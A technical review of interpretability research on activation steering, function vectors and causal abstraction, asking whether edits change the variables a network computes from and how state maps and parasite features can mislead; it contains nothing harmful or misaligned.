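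Researchers can still reintroduce the circularity through the state map if they try one readout after another until the steering results fit. They can prevent this by choosing the readouts from unsteered runs or interchange interventions, then testing them on new vectors and combinations of vectors. This would also help with a problem that Jørgensen and colleagues raise. Developers can try to make a language model more honest by training it on human feedback or on written principles, but people have no shared intuition about whether these count as the same intervention. With a fixed readout for honesty, researchers can measure whether both methods and a steering vector change the same variable.

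## Experiments on whether steering changes the state a network computes from

Two edits can lead a network to the same answer in different ways. One changes a stored value, from which the network then computes its answer, while the other leaves that value alone and pushes later layers towards the answer. To tell them apart, researchers need a task in which they know what the network should do with a changed value. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Benjamin Shih, John Winnicki and Eric Darve trained language models on such a task and compared the results with ordinary steering.

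### Tracking a hidden bit

The model reads a three-bit starting state and up to six moves, and outputs the state after each move. Each move flips one of two visible bits, so you can work these bits out by counting how often each move occurs. The third bit also depends on the order of the moves. If Q flips the first visible bit and T flips the second, then "Q, T" and "T, Q" both change the visible bits from 00 to 11, but they give opposite third bits. Shih and colleagues call the third bit hidden, although the model outputs it too.

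The rule for the hidden bit comes from one of two mathematical structures, the quaternion group Q₈ and the dihedral group D₈. In Q₈, making move T twice restores the visible bits but flips the hidden one, while in D₈ it restores all three. In both, the high-level mechanism has the form

H′ := H xor f(M, V)

where H is the current hidden bit, H′ is the next one, M is the next move and V is the pair of visible bits. The groups differ only in the function f.

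Shih and colleagues compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. One was the original model, one had learned to give only the final state, and one had learned to write every intermediate state. They edited the activations at layer 12, at the token where the model had just written the hidden bit. For each of the eight states s, they computed the average activation μ(s). To change s into the state s̃ with the same visible bits and the opposite hidden bit, they used

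h ← h + Π(μ(s̃) − μ(s))

where Π keeps only the part of the difference that lies in 16 chosen dimensions out of 3,584. This makes it a rank-16 edit. The written token stayed the same, so the text still showed the old bit.

In the version that writes intermediate states, the next hidden bit followed from the edited state in 80% of cases for Q₈ and 91% for D₈. With rank-16 edits in random directions, or in directions perpendicular to the chosen ones, it did so in about 2% of cases. A replication in Mistral-7B gave 93% and 94%.

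The other two versions stayed at chance, even though a probe could read the current bit perfectly from the activations of all three. The probe's accuracy is unsurprising, since the bit is the token the model has just processed. Every version therefore had a perfect state map, but only one computed the next state from the value that map reads.

### Supplying a state or supplying an answer

Shih and colleagues tested whether an edit contains a ready-made answer for the next step, in which case changing the next move would not affect the model's answer. They kept the edited state fixed and swapped the move, using cases in which the two moves lead to different hidden bits. The share of answers that fitted the actual move exceeded the share that fitted the alternative by 0.57 in Q₈ and 0.68 in D₈. Since the bit has only two values, the model followed the actual move in about 79% and 84% of these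 cases.

An edit that encoded "reverse your next answer" would also pass this move-swap test, because flipping H flips H′ whatever the move. Another test makes this explanation less plausible. The researchers copied an activation from a run in which the model really was in state s̃, choosing runs whose own next hidden bit was wrong for the current move. The model gave the right bit for the current move in 80% of cases for Q₈ and 90% for D₈. There is no reason to expect an activation from an ordinary run to contain an instruction to reverse the answer, so a stored bit is the better explanation. The remaining 20% and 10% are ambiguous because, with only two possible answers, copying the other run's next bit gives the same result as ignoring the edit.

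The change also lasted when the model wrote its own intermediate states. Shih and colleagues kept only the runs that were correct up to the edit, 46% for Q₈ and 77% for D₈. In the Q₈ runs they kept, the next bit followed the edited state 66% of the time, below the 70% threshold they had set in advance, and the final answer followed it 72% of the time. For D₈, the figures were 90% and 85%.

They also looked for how the bit reaches the next computation. In Q₈, blocking a single attention connection at layer 22, from the edited token to the point where the model predicts the next state, removed 94% of the effect. In D₈, blocking four connections removed 69%.

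### A flip instead of a shift

Like steering, this successful edit adds a vector, but the vector depends on the current state. For each setting of the visible bits, the researchers add one vector to turn 0 into 1 and its opposite to turn 1 into 0. Suppose, for simplicity, that the component storing H is −1 when H is 0 and 1 when H is 1, and that later layers read its sign.

| H before | Component before | After always adding 2 | H | After adding 2 or −2 | H |
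|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Always adding 2 corresponds to the hard intervention H ← 1, provided that later layers treat 3 like 1. Adding or subtracting 2 depending on the current state corresponds to negating H. No fixed addition along this direction could negate H, because it would have to raise the lower value above 0 and also lower the higher value below 0.

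On any single run, negating H has the same effect as fixing it at the opposite value. The two interventions differ only when the same rule must apply to all runs, because a negated bit still depends on the earlier moves and a fixed bit does not.

The effect of repeating the edit depends on how the researcher determines the current state. If the researcher takes it from the written text, which still shows 0, adding 2 twice moves the component from −1 to 3, and H stays at 1. If the researcher reads the activation again before the second edit, the component returns to −1, so only this procedure behaves like negation when repeated.

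### Function vectors

Function vectors are a widely used form of steering with averaged activations. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) studied prompts that demonstrate a task through examples, such as pairs of English and French words. They looked for the attention heads that carry the task. Attention heads are the components that move information between tokens. To test a head, they ran the model on prompts with shuffled answers, replaced the head's output with its average over correct prompts, and measured how much more probable the right answer became. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the most effective heads.

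Adding the vector about a third of the way through the model GPT-J raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%, on prompts that contained no examples. In the larger Llama 2 70B, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. The vector controls behaviour, but these results do not show whether it recreates a state that the model would reach by itself.

Shih and colleagues first built function vectors for the Q₈ task. They made one for each setting of the visible bits and added or subtracted it according to the current hidden bit, again to cause a flip. This produced the intended next bit in 64% of new cases, compared with 80% for the rank-16 edit. However, the vector was 2.19 times as large as the rank-16 edit, and only 6–13% of its squared length lay in the 16 dimensions that store the bit. The vector does not write the bit directly, though later layers may convert it into a change in the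 stored bit.

### Steering compared with natural activations

They then tested ordinary word tasks, using Qwen2.5-7B to put verbs into the past tense and Llama-3.1-8B to translate English into Spanish. For each of 64 new queries per model, they prepared a prompt with ten correct examples and a version with the examples' answers shuffled. They edited the run on the shuffled prompt and measured the change in the log-odds of the right answer over a fixed wrong one.

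As a reference, they replaced the last token's activation with the one from the correct run, at the chosen layer and every later layer. This raised the log-odds by 4.41 in Qwen and 2.64 in Llama, and both models then preferred the right answer on all 64 prompts. The table gives the other effects as fractions of this reference.

| Edit at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Activation from the correct run | 0.014 | −0.015 |
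| Function vector, full size | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector, natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Natural difference, enlarged to the function vector's size | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Function vector for another task, same size | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random vector, same size | 0.175 | −0.316 |

"Natural size" is the distance between the activations in the shuffled run and the correct run. The function vectors were 77 times as large as the median distance in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. Copying the model's own activation did not work, and neither did a vector of natural size. Both should have worked if steering worked by recreating that activation.

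The vectors may shift the log-odds roughly in proportion to their size, as in the account of steering as a change in prior belief. In Qwen, dividing the enlarged vector's effect of 0.544 by its scaling factor of 77 gives 0.007, which matches the effect measured at natural size. In Llama, the same calculation gives 0.032, which lies within the uncertainty of the measured 0.017. The small effect at natural size therefore doesn't mean that the vector needs to pass a threshold, but two sizes per model are too few to establish that the effect is proportional.

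The researchers made their edits at layers 7 and 8, but the heads that supplied the function vectors are in layers 16 to 18 in Qwen and layer 13 in Llama. The copied activation may also have failed, then, simply because the last token does not yet contain the task at the edited layers. Steering would in that case resemble adding to D in the earlier example Y := A + D, where D is 0 on every input. Copying activations at the layers of those heads would be a more favourable test of whether the model stores the task at the last token.

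The comparison vectors also limit what the edit could correspond to in the high-level model. In Llama, only the translation vector helped clearly. In Qwen, a vector for another task worked at least as well as the past-tense vector, so the edit can't correspond to setting a task variable to "past tense".

Shih and colleagues found no stored task in two further tests. In one, they added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later layer. If the model had converted the vector into a lasting representation of the task, the effect should have survived. In all 14 cases, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network. In the other test, they assigned the right answer to one of two arbitrary labels and then swapped the labels. The unsteered models usually followed the swap, but the effect of steering did not.

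These results cover one task and one layer per model, and the researchers chose both because steering worked well there. The copied activation replaced only the one at the last token, so the task could be stored at other tokens or spread over several. The difference between Qwen and Llama may be due to the task or the layer rather than the model.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested function vectors more broadly, on 12 tasks in each of six models. In 10 of the 72 combinations, steering worked even though applying the model's own output step to its intermediate activations never revealed the right answer. A small trained network could read the answer in five of these ten. This is limited evidence against a stored state, because a model could store which task to perform without yet storing the answer. In Mistral, steering made the answer much more readable at intermediate layers,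 while in Llama and Gemma it barely changed readability there but worked equally well. Adding a function vector may therefore work through different mechanisms in different models.

The vectors also seem to encode the format of the prompts they came from. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found that function vectors for the same concept are nearly perpendicular if one comes from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. A high-level model that maps both vectors to the same value of a "concept" variable would predict the same effects for both, but each vector worked best on prompts of the format it came from.

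### Straight lines and curves

Steering with a fixed vector can fail even when a network stores a concept clearly. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) studied concepts whose values lie along curves in activation space. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the days of the week form a loop.

Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0), and later layers map each point to the nearest day. The vector from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Friday, at (−0.90, −0.43), gives (−1.28, 0.35), which is nearest to Thursday.

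| Day before | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After adding the Monday-to-Tuesday vector | Tue | Wed | Wed | Thu | Thu | Fri | Mon |
| After rotating by one day | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun | Mon |

Here, adding the same vector to every day has a definite but strange high-level counterpart, which moves some days forward, moves others back, and leaves two unchanged. Moving every day forward by one corresponds instead to a rotation, which adds a different vector to each day.

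Wurgaft and colleagues asked the model questions such as what day comes four days after Monday, and similar ones about months, letters and ages. For each possible answer, they averaged the activations at the last token in layer 28, then fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They moved the activation from one average to another in 50 steps, either in a straight line or along the curve. At each step, they measured the distance from the model's output probabilities to the closest point on a second curve, fitted to the model's unedited outputs. The table gives the total of these distances for each path, so lower numbers mean more natural outputs.

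| Task | Straight line | Along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

Probability moved from each value to its neighbours in order along the curve. It jumped between distant values on the straight line, and near the middle unrelated words sometimes became more probable than any single value. This may be because the straight line can pass close to the centre of the circle, where no day is much nearer than the others. For example, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday is (0.05, 0.22).

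The researchers also searched for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs. The resulting paths fitted the activation curve better than straight lines did, with an R² (where 1 is a perfect fit) of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages. In another task, the model read random walks over 25 words arranged in a 5 × 5 grid. Moving along one coordinate of a fitted surface changed the row with little effect on the column, and moving along the other did the reverse. This is evidence that an edit can change one high-level variable without changing another, which a steering vector often fails to do.

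However, the comparison between lines and curves isn't entirely even. For the curve, the researchers replaced only 64 components of the activation and kept the rest from the current prompt. For the straight line, they replaced the whole activation with a point between two averages. Some of the unnatural outputs may therefore come from losing information about the prompt rather than from the shape of the path.

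Both procedures replace the prompt's own activation with a fixed point instead of adding to it, so both are hard interventions, even though the paper calls the straight-line version linear steering. Installing the average activation for Thursday corresponds to setting the answer to Thursday in a high-level model with seven days, but a point near the middle of the circle has no counterpart in that model.

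*Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes an edit for image generators that does shift a position along a curve. An encoder e reads the current position from the activation h, and a function γ turns positions into points on the curve. The edit is

h ← h + γ(e(h) + α) − γ(e(h))

If the curve is a straight line, γ(z) = c + zw, the added vector is αw for every input, as in ordinary steering. On the circle of days, a step of one day gives the rotation in the table. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) learns the curve without labels, which could extend these methods to concepts whose values researchers can't list in order.

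### Learning where to edit

Whereas these methods begin with the activations that occur for different values of a concept, Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, begin with the behaviour an edit should produce. Researchers searching for a high-level variable usually write a complete algorithm for the task and run it to find the expected result of each interchange intervention. Muratore and Mathis point out that the search uses only this expected result, so their method needs only a list of possible answers and a rule for how the answer should change. They call this pair a semantic program.

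In one task, the question is what colour coconuts are, and the options are labelled X, C, P and A. Brown is the second option, so the right answer is C. The variable is the position of the right option. If the researcher copies it from a question whose fourth option is right, the answer should become A. The method learns a small set of directions such that copying only the components along them has this effect. The target comes from the model's own answer to the other question, so training requires no answer key.

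On a public benchmark, the method performed about as well as distributed alignment search, an established method that uses the complete algorithm. For the position variable in this task, copying gave the expected answer in 91–100% of cases at the best layer in three models. Distributed alignment search also scored 91–100%, and random directions scored 33%. The method did worse on a task about the country, continent and language of cities, where the model's own answers were often uncertain.

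The two questions can use different labels, so the task also allows a test like the one with conflicting hidden bits. When the labels differed, the model chose the label from its own question at the other question's position 67% of the time, and the other question's label 9% of the time. Most successful edits therefore supplied a position rather than an answer. The older method did slightly better, at 77% and 5%.

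Muratore and Mathis then changed the labels without retraining. Copying from a question with digits to one with letters worked in 92–96% of cases, but copying from letters to digits worked in only 45–49%. The model answered 95% of questions with digits correctly, so it must also use information outside the learned directions for those questions. The consistency condition can hold for one format and fail for another, so a claim that the directions store "the position" needs to specify the format.

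The method can also produce a requested answer without a second question to copy from. A controller compares the requested log-odds of the options with the current ones and adds a vector in proportion to the gap. If the model already gives the requested answer, it adds nothing. In a simplified case with one number, an edit that closes a share k of the gap turns the current value c into

(1 − k)c + k · target

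The edit is a hard intervention when k = 1, because the old value disappears, and a soft one when k is between 0 and 1, because the result still depends on c.

The controller produced the requested option in 94.8% of cases with directions trained jointly for copying and control, 82% with directions from distributed alignment search, and 34% with random directions. It could also produce mixtures, such as an even split between two options, more accurately than copying from the most similar question.

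A harder test used the carry in two-digit addition. For 47 + 28, changing the carry changes the answer from 75 to 65. The network wrote the sum the edit was meant to produce in 64% of cases, where chance was 50%. When only the two sums were compared, the intended one was more probable in 93% of cases, but the network often wrote a third number that the high-level model doesn't contain.

Muratore and Mathis also limited the size of the added vector to the 95th percentile of the differences between randomly paired prompts, so their edits were not unusually large by this standard. The function vectors were unusually large, but they were compared with the differences between two versions of one prompt with the same query, which are likely to be smaller than the differences between unrelated prompts.

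### High-level counterparts of the edits

An experiment can test the consistency condition only if it has a high-level mechanism that predicts what happens after the edit. The four groups of experiments differ in how much that mechanism predicts.

| Edit | Amount added or value installed | High-level counterpart | Prediction tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-16 edit of the hidden bit | vector that depends on the current state | negation of the bit | next bit under different moves |
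| Function vector in the word tasks | same vector on every prompt | none established | a more probable right answer |
| Movement along a curve | fixed point on the curve | setting the answer | the answer itself |
| Copying along learned directions | components from another run | setting the position | label at that position |
| Controller | vector that depends on the current and requested answers | approximately setting the answer's probabilities | requested answer |

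The hidden-bit experiments are the strongest test, because the researchers combined the edit with different moves and the high-level model predicts a result for each combination. However, they cover only one variable, in models that had learned to write it down. Copying the position tests a shorter chain, from the position to a label. Movement along a curve tests the least, because the edited concept is the answer and only a few layers remain after the edit. Wurgaft and colleagues list editing intermediate variables as future work.

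Most tasks have no known rule like the one for the hidden bit. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) compare states without such a rule in *Hidden APIs in Language Models*. They let the model process the beginning of a prompt and only then choose the next operation. They count two internal states as equivalent if both lead to the same responses to the operations tested, though the states may still differ under an untested operation. In a blind test on 16 models with known internal structure, their method identified the type of structure in 14.

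None of these experiments tests a fixed steering vector on a variable with a known update rule. The hidden-bit edits and the controller both adjust the vector to the current state, while the word tasks use a fixed vector but have no such rule. One could fill this gap by adding the same vector on every run of the state-tracking task, at increasing strengths and with different next moves. If the stored bit works like the −1 and 1 in the simplified example, a weak vector should change nothing and a strong one should set the bit to 1. The next bit should then depend only on the move and the visible bits. If the next answer became 1 whatever the move, the vector would be supplying the answer directly rather than changing the stored bit.

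## What passing the consistency test does not show

An edit can produce every result that a high-level model predicts even if the network doesn't use the model's variable when it runs unedited. How easily this happens depends partly on which state maps researchers allow.

### State maps that do the computing

Suppose a network receives two bits, a and b, and outputs b. Its activation is the pair (a, b), and the next layer outputs 1 if the second number is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. A researcher proposes an algorithm that contains a pointless check:

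C := a, Y := b if C = a, and not b otherwise

Without interventions, the algorithm also outputs b. An interchange intervention should distinguish it from the network. Copying C from an input with the other value of a reverses Y in the algorithm, but the network lacks the check that causes this reversal.

An unrestricted state map can hide this difference. For example, the map could describe each activation by two new numbers, C and R, where R = 2a + b on ordinary inputs. Some combinations, such as C = 1 with R = 1, never occur on ordinary inputs, so the map can pair them with any unused activations, including ones that give the required output.

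| Input a, b | Output | C, R after copying C | Activation paired with it | New output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 0 | 10, 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 10, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0, 2 | 11, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 3 | 11, 0 | 0 |

The output now reverses in every case, as the algorithm predicts, but the check happens in the state map, which works like a lookup table. No linear map could do this, because copying C from (1, 0) into (0, 0) must raise the second number, while copying it from (1, 1) into (0, 1) must lower it. The two activations differ by the same vector in both cases, so a linear map would make the same change both times.

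Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that unrestricted one-to-one maps can match any algorithm to any network under five conditions. The set of possible inputs must be countable, different inputs must give different activations in every layer, and every layer must have activations that lead to each output. The network must have enough units in the right order to hold the algorithm's variables, and must already give the algorithm's outputs. The theorem covers interventions that copy values from other runs.

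In experiments, the maps worked even when the last condition failed. Sutter and colleagues used invertible neural networks as state maps and tested Pythia language models on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The high-level variable recorded the order of the names. Models with random weights can't do this task, but copying the variable in them still gave the algorithm's answer in every case, at all model sizes. When rotations were used as the maps, their scores followed the largest model's ability more closely as it learned the task, though they were sometimes higher than the model's own scores.

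Testing on new kinds of input is another safeguard. The flexible map failed when the test sentences used names absent from its training data, as a lookup table would.

Restricting maps to linear ones can miss variables that a network stores non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* mentions small recurrent networks that store sequences this way, though in 2025 it reported no known example in a pretrained language model. It links the question of linearity to the choice of which low-level operations count as evidence for an abstraction.

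### Joining two unrelated directions

Linear maps can also mislead. Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers correctly, and its activations at some layer include two components, D and S. D is 1 or 1.2 if the units digits produce a carry, and −1 or −1.2 if they don't, but later layers ignore D and use a carry stored elsewhere. Later layers would add 10 to the answer if S were above 1, and subtract 10 if it were below −1, but S stays between −0.5 and 0.5 on ordinary inputs.

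Now define two new coordinates:

P = D, Q = S − 2D

The linear map given by D = P and S = Q + 2P is invertible. Because S includes 2P, copying P from another run while keeping Q changes S by twice the difference in D. Suppose D = 1 and S = 0.5 for 27 + 64, and D = −1 and S = −0.5 for 18 + 11.

| Base | Source of P | D, S after | Network's answer | Answer with the source's carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
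| 27 + 64 | 18 + 11 | −1, −3.5 | 81 | 81 |
| 18 + 11 | 27 + 64 | 1, 3.5 | 39 | 39 |
| 27 + 64 | 38 + 45 | 1.2, 0.9 | 91 | 91 |
| 18 + 11 | 12 + 34 | −1.2, −0.9 | 29 | 29 |

P passes as the carry in every row. Yet setting D and S to 0 on every run wouldn't change a single answer.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, call such a combination a parasite feature. Their Theorem 1 states that an invertible linear map can create one from a direction that detects a concept and a separate direction that steers the output. The two directions must not be parallel, and the classes must be far enough apart. If k is the factor that converts a difference in D into a movement of S (2 in the example), there must be a k with

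(m + t) / 2δ < k < g / w

Here t is the threshold at which S changes the output, m is the largest size of S on ordinary inputs, and g is the smallest distance from S to a threshold. δ is the smallest size of D, and w is the largest difference in D between two inputs of the same class. In the example, k must be between 1.5/2 = 0.75 and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5.

The proof constructs the edit

h + (r · (h′ − h))w

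where h and h′ are the activations of the base and the source, r is the direction the edit reads, and the vector w (unlike the number w above) is the direction it writes. In the example, r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 2). Copying between classes changes D by at least 2δ, which moves S by more than m + t and takes it past the opposite threshold. Copying within a class moves S by less than g, so it crosses no threshold.

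The edit therefore leaves the output unchanged within a class. This is correct only if the unedited network already gives the algorithm's answer. The theorem does not list this condition, but the adder meets it.

With a rotation, r and w are the same direction, so the edit can't amplify the difference. If two runs have the same S, a rotation moves S by at most half their difference in D. For D values of 1 and −1, this would take S from 0.5 to −0.5, which isn't enough to change the answer. A second theorem shows that rotations can still create parasite features under stricter conditions, including δ > m + t.

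### Parasite features in language models

To test whether trained models allow such combinations, Sutter and colleagues looked for a rule that no competent model of English should follow, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. They used a rotation followed by a linear map on two of the new coordinates. In Pythia-1B, copying the learned variable from a sentence about a woman made a plural verb more likely. In GPT-2 Medium, even a rotation alone raised the odds of the intended verb form about twelvefold at the best layer. The unedited model doesn't follow the rule, so these results show control over the verb but not a full match with the algorithm.

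The carry in two-digit addition is a more worrying case, because a researcher could reasonably expect a network to use it. In Llama 3.1 8B, rotations had failed to find a carry variable, but the more flexible map found one that passed the test at layer 20. Deleting the two coordinates reduced the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of directions left it at 99.1%. The small drop is strong evidence against the variable but not proof, since other parts of a network can sometimes compensate for a deletion. The same method could also use the carry to change the answer by any amount from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% success, although no sensible addition algorithm contains those variables.

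The researchers then moved activations to points throughout the plane of the two learned coordinates. Inputs with and without a carry formed separate clusters, but both lay where the answer stays the same. The answer rose or fell by 10 only when activations moved in the perpendicular direction. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, by contrast, singular and plural subjects each lay in the region that produces the matching verb form.

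This difference suggests a test that also works in the adder. If P holds the carry and Q is irrelevant to the answer, copying Q alone should change nothing, and copying both should have the same effect as copying P alone.

| Copied from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 | S after | Network's answer | High-level prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | −3.5 | 81 | 81 |
| Q | 3.5 | 101 | 91 |
| P and Q | −0.5 | 91 | 81 |

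The last two rows show that P is not the carry. Beckers and Halpern's restriction sets already pair an intervention on Q alone with the empty intervention, so the consistency condition fails once researchers allow the intervention on Q.

Additive steering can mislead in a similar way, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that linear probes could too. In the adder, the sign of D + S predicts the carry perfectly. A steering vector that adds 2 to both components changes the answer to 18 + 11 from 29 to 39, as if it had switched the carry on. But it also changes the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 101, although that sum already has a carry. Researchers who claim that a vector switches a yes-or-no concept on should also test it on inputs where the concept is already present.

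Makelov and colleagues had earlier described a special case in which the steering direction doesn't distinguish ordinary inputs at all. Wu and colleagues replied that using directions that have no effect on later layers doesn't by itself make an edit wrong, since genuine representations can lie partly along such directions. The fault in the adder is that copying P turns a difference in D into a change in S, which never happens when the network runs unedited.

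### Edits that leave the natural activations

The successful edits in the adder push S to −3.5 or 3.5, far outside its ordinary range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show that edits commonly produce activations outside the natural set. For example, if natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, at distance 1.41 from the centre. Copying single coordinates between natural activations always gives another natural activation only if the natural activations fill a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

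Edited activations differed from natural ones more than natural ones differed among themselves for all three methods tested: adding an average difference between classes, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and copying along learned directions.

A departure from naturally occurring activations is harmless if later layers ignore it, and can be harmless if they use only part of the information. Suppose later layers depend only on the sign of a component that is usually 1 on short texts and 5 on long ones. Copying the 1 into a long text creates a combination that never occurs naturally, but the sign and the output stay the same. A departure that doesn't change the output may still alter an intermediate layer, which matters if the claim is about that layer.

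A small network from the paper shows how an edit can reach the right answer by the wrong route. Four activations x₁ to x₄ feed three units:

- Unit 1: max(0, 0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5)
- Unit 2: max(0, x₂ − 0.5)
- Unit 3: max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

The network answers A if their total is positive and B otherwise. Each class has two natural activations, and the average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

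| Activations | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A: 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B: 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B: 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| first B plus the difference: 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| second B plus the difference: 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Adding the vector changes the network's answer from B to A on both B inputs. On the first, it does this by activating unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. A researcher who checked only the answers would conclude that the vector moves the network into its normal state for A.

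Unused routes can also have delayed effects. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, C, that depends on unit 3 and on a separate context value. After the edit to the first B input, the network answers A if the context value is below 0.75 and C if it is higher. On the unedited inputs, it answers C only if the context value is above 1.25. Tests that use only context values below 0.75 would therefore miss the side effect. Large steering vectors, such as function vectors dozens of times the size of natural differences, need particular care for this reason.

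### Keeping edits close to natural activations

One remedy is to move an edited activation to the nearest average of natural A activations. In the small network, this gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) in both cases, which silences all three units and returns the answer to B. Grant and colleagues take this as confirmation that the original effect came from outside the natural set. But the remedy also removes the effect on the second B input, even though that effect used the normal unit 1. An average of natural activations is not always natural. Here, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) is halfway between two natural A activations, but the network doesn't classify it as A.

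Their main proposal instead changes the search for a state map. For each copied value, they find natural activations whose high-level variables have the values that the edit should produce. They average these activations and penalise differences in position or angle between the edited activation and the average. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought edited activations closer to natural ones without making the edits less successful.

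The researchers also trained small networks on artificial activations with two known features. They measured the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance that points in one set would have to move to turn it into another. When they searched for a map using only a version of the penalty instead of the usual objective, this distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007. Edits succeeded in more than 99% of cases with either method, but the maps learned with the penalty did better on a group of classes absent from their training. Across 30 runs, the distance in training accounted for 73% of the variation in success on new classes.

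In the adder, the penalty would count against copying P, because no natural activation has S near −3.5. It would work less well if other inputs naturally produced the same values as the edit. In a language model, for example, plural subjects may naturally produce the values that steer towards plural verbs, so an edit based on gender could produce activations close to natural ones. Grant and colleagues note that smaller departures reduce the risk of unused routes but don't eliminate it, and that their artificial tests are simple.

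### Different vectors with the same effect

Even when an edit uses a normal route, its effect on the output may not be enough to tell what it changed. In the adder, adding 2 to S raises the answer by 10, and so does adding 2 to both D and S. If the state map reads the carry from D, only the second edit changes the carry.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) make this argument for small edits in general in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. To a first approximation, adding αv to the activations changes the model's next-token scores by αJ(x)v, where the matrix J(x) depends on the prompt x. If J(x)v₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect. They conclude that infinitely many steering vectors are equivalent.

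The argument establishes this for one prompt at a time, but equivalence requires the same v₀ to have no effect on the output for any prompt. Suppose the output depends only on the first of two components for one prompt and only on the second for another. Each prompt then has a direction that doesn't affect its output, but only the zero vector has no effect on both outputs.

The experimental evidence is also weaker than it appears. The researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct towards five traits, such as politeness, and added random vectors of length 1 perpendicular to the steering vector. The average classifier scores for texts generated with and without the extra vector differed by about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. The researchers count these differences as negligible.

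However, the models' scores for the next token changed considerably when the perpendicular vector was as long as the steering vector. For formality in Qwen, steering moved these scores by a distance of 44, and the perpendicular vector moved them by another 41. In Llama, the distances were 119 and 64. The classifiers may have missed differences that another test would detect.

Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that the perpendicular vector changed the scores only 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as replacing the steering vector with a random one. But a replacement removes one vector and adds another, so the step is about 1.41 times as long as the perpendicular vector. If all directions had equal and unrelated effects, the ratio would be 1/1.41 ≈ 0.71, and in Qwen it was between 0.67 and 0.73.

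They also estimate that 86–94% of directions have no effect, because natural activations vary little along them. The adder is a counterexample to this inference, since S varies less than D but only S can change the answer. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't check whether the directions with little variation are the ones that have no effect on later layers.

These objections don't undermine their central warning, which Joshi and colleagues share, that similar outputs can't show that one particular direction represents a concept. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that state maps between a given pair of models aren't unique either. If two maps assign different high-level counterparts to the same edit, researchers can compare the maps' predictions for further interventions. Choosing a readout only after seeing the results would bring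 back the circularity that Jørgensen and colleagues describe.

### When a change of coordinates preserves a concept

Two networks may store the same concept in different coordinates. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) study which of these differences matter when each concept occupies a block of coordinates. They prove that a one-to-one change of coordinates preserves every constructive abstraction built on given blocks if and only if it recodes each block separately and then, at most, rearranges the coordinates. If it rearranges them, the assignment of blocks to concepts must change to match.

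A change of coordinates that mixes blocks can turn a hard intervention into a different kind of intervention. Let the bits X₁ and X₂ represent two concepts, and change the coordinates to Y₁ = X₁ xor X₂ and Y₂ = X₂. Fixing X₁ at 0 then sets Y₁ to the value of Y₂ instead of to a constant. The parasite feature involves the same kind of mixing, since Q = S − 2D combines two separate components.

Some abstractions remain valid when a change mixes variables from different blocks. Suppose one concept is X₁ xor X₂ and another is X₃ xor X₄. Replacing X₁ with X₁ xor X₃ and X₂ with X₂ xor X₃ mixes the blocks, but X₃ cancels out of the first concept. The theorem therefore identifies which changes are safe for all abstractions, and other changes need a separate check.

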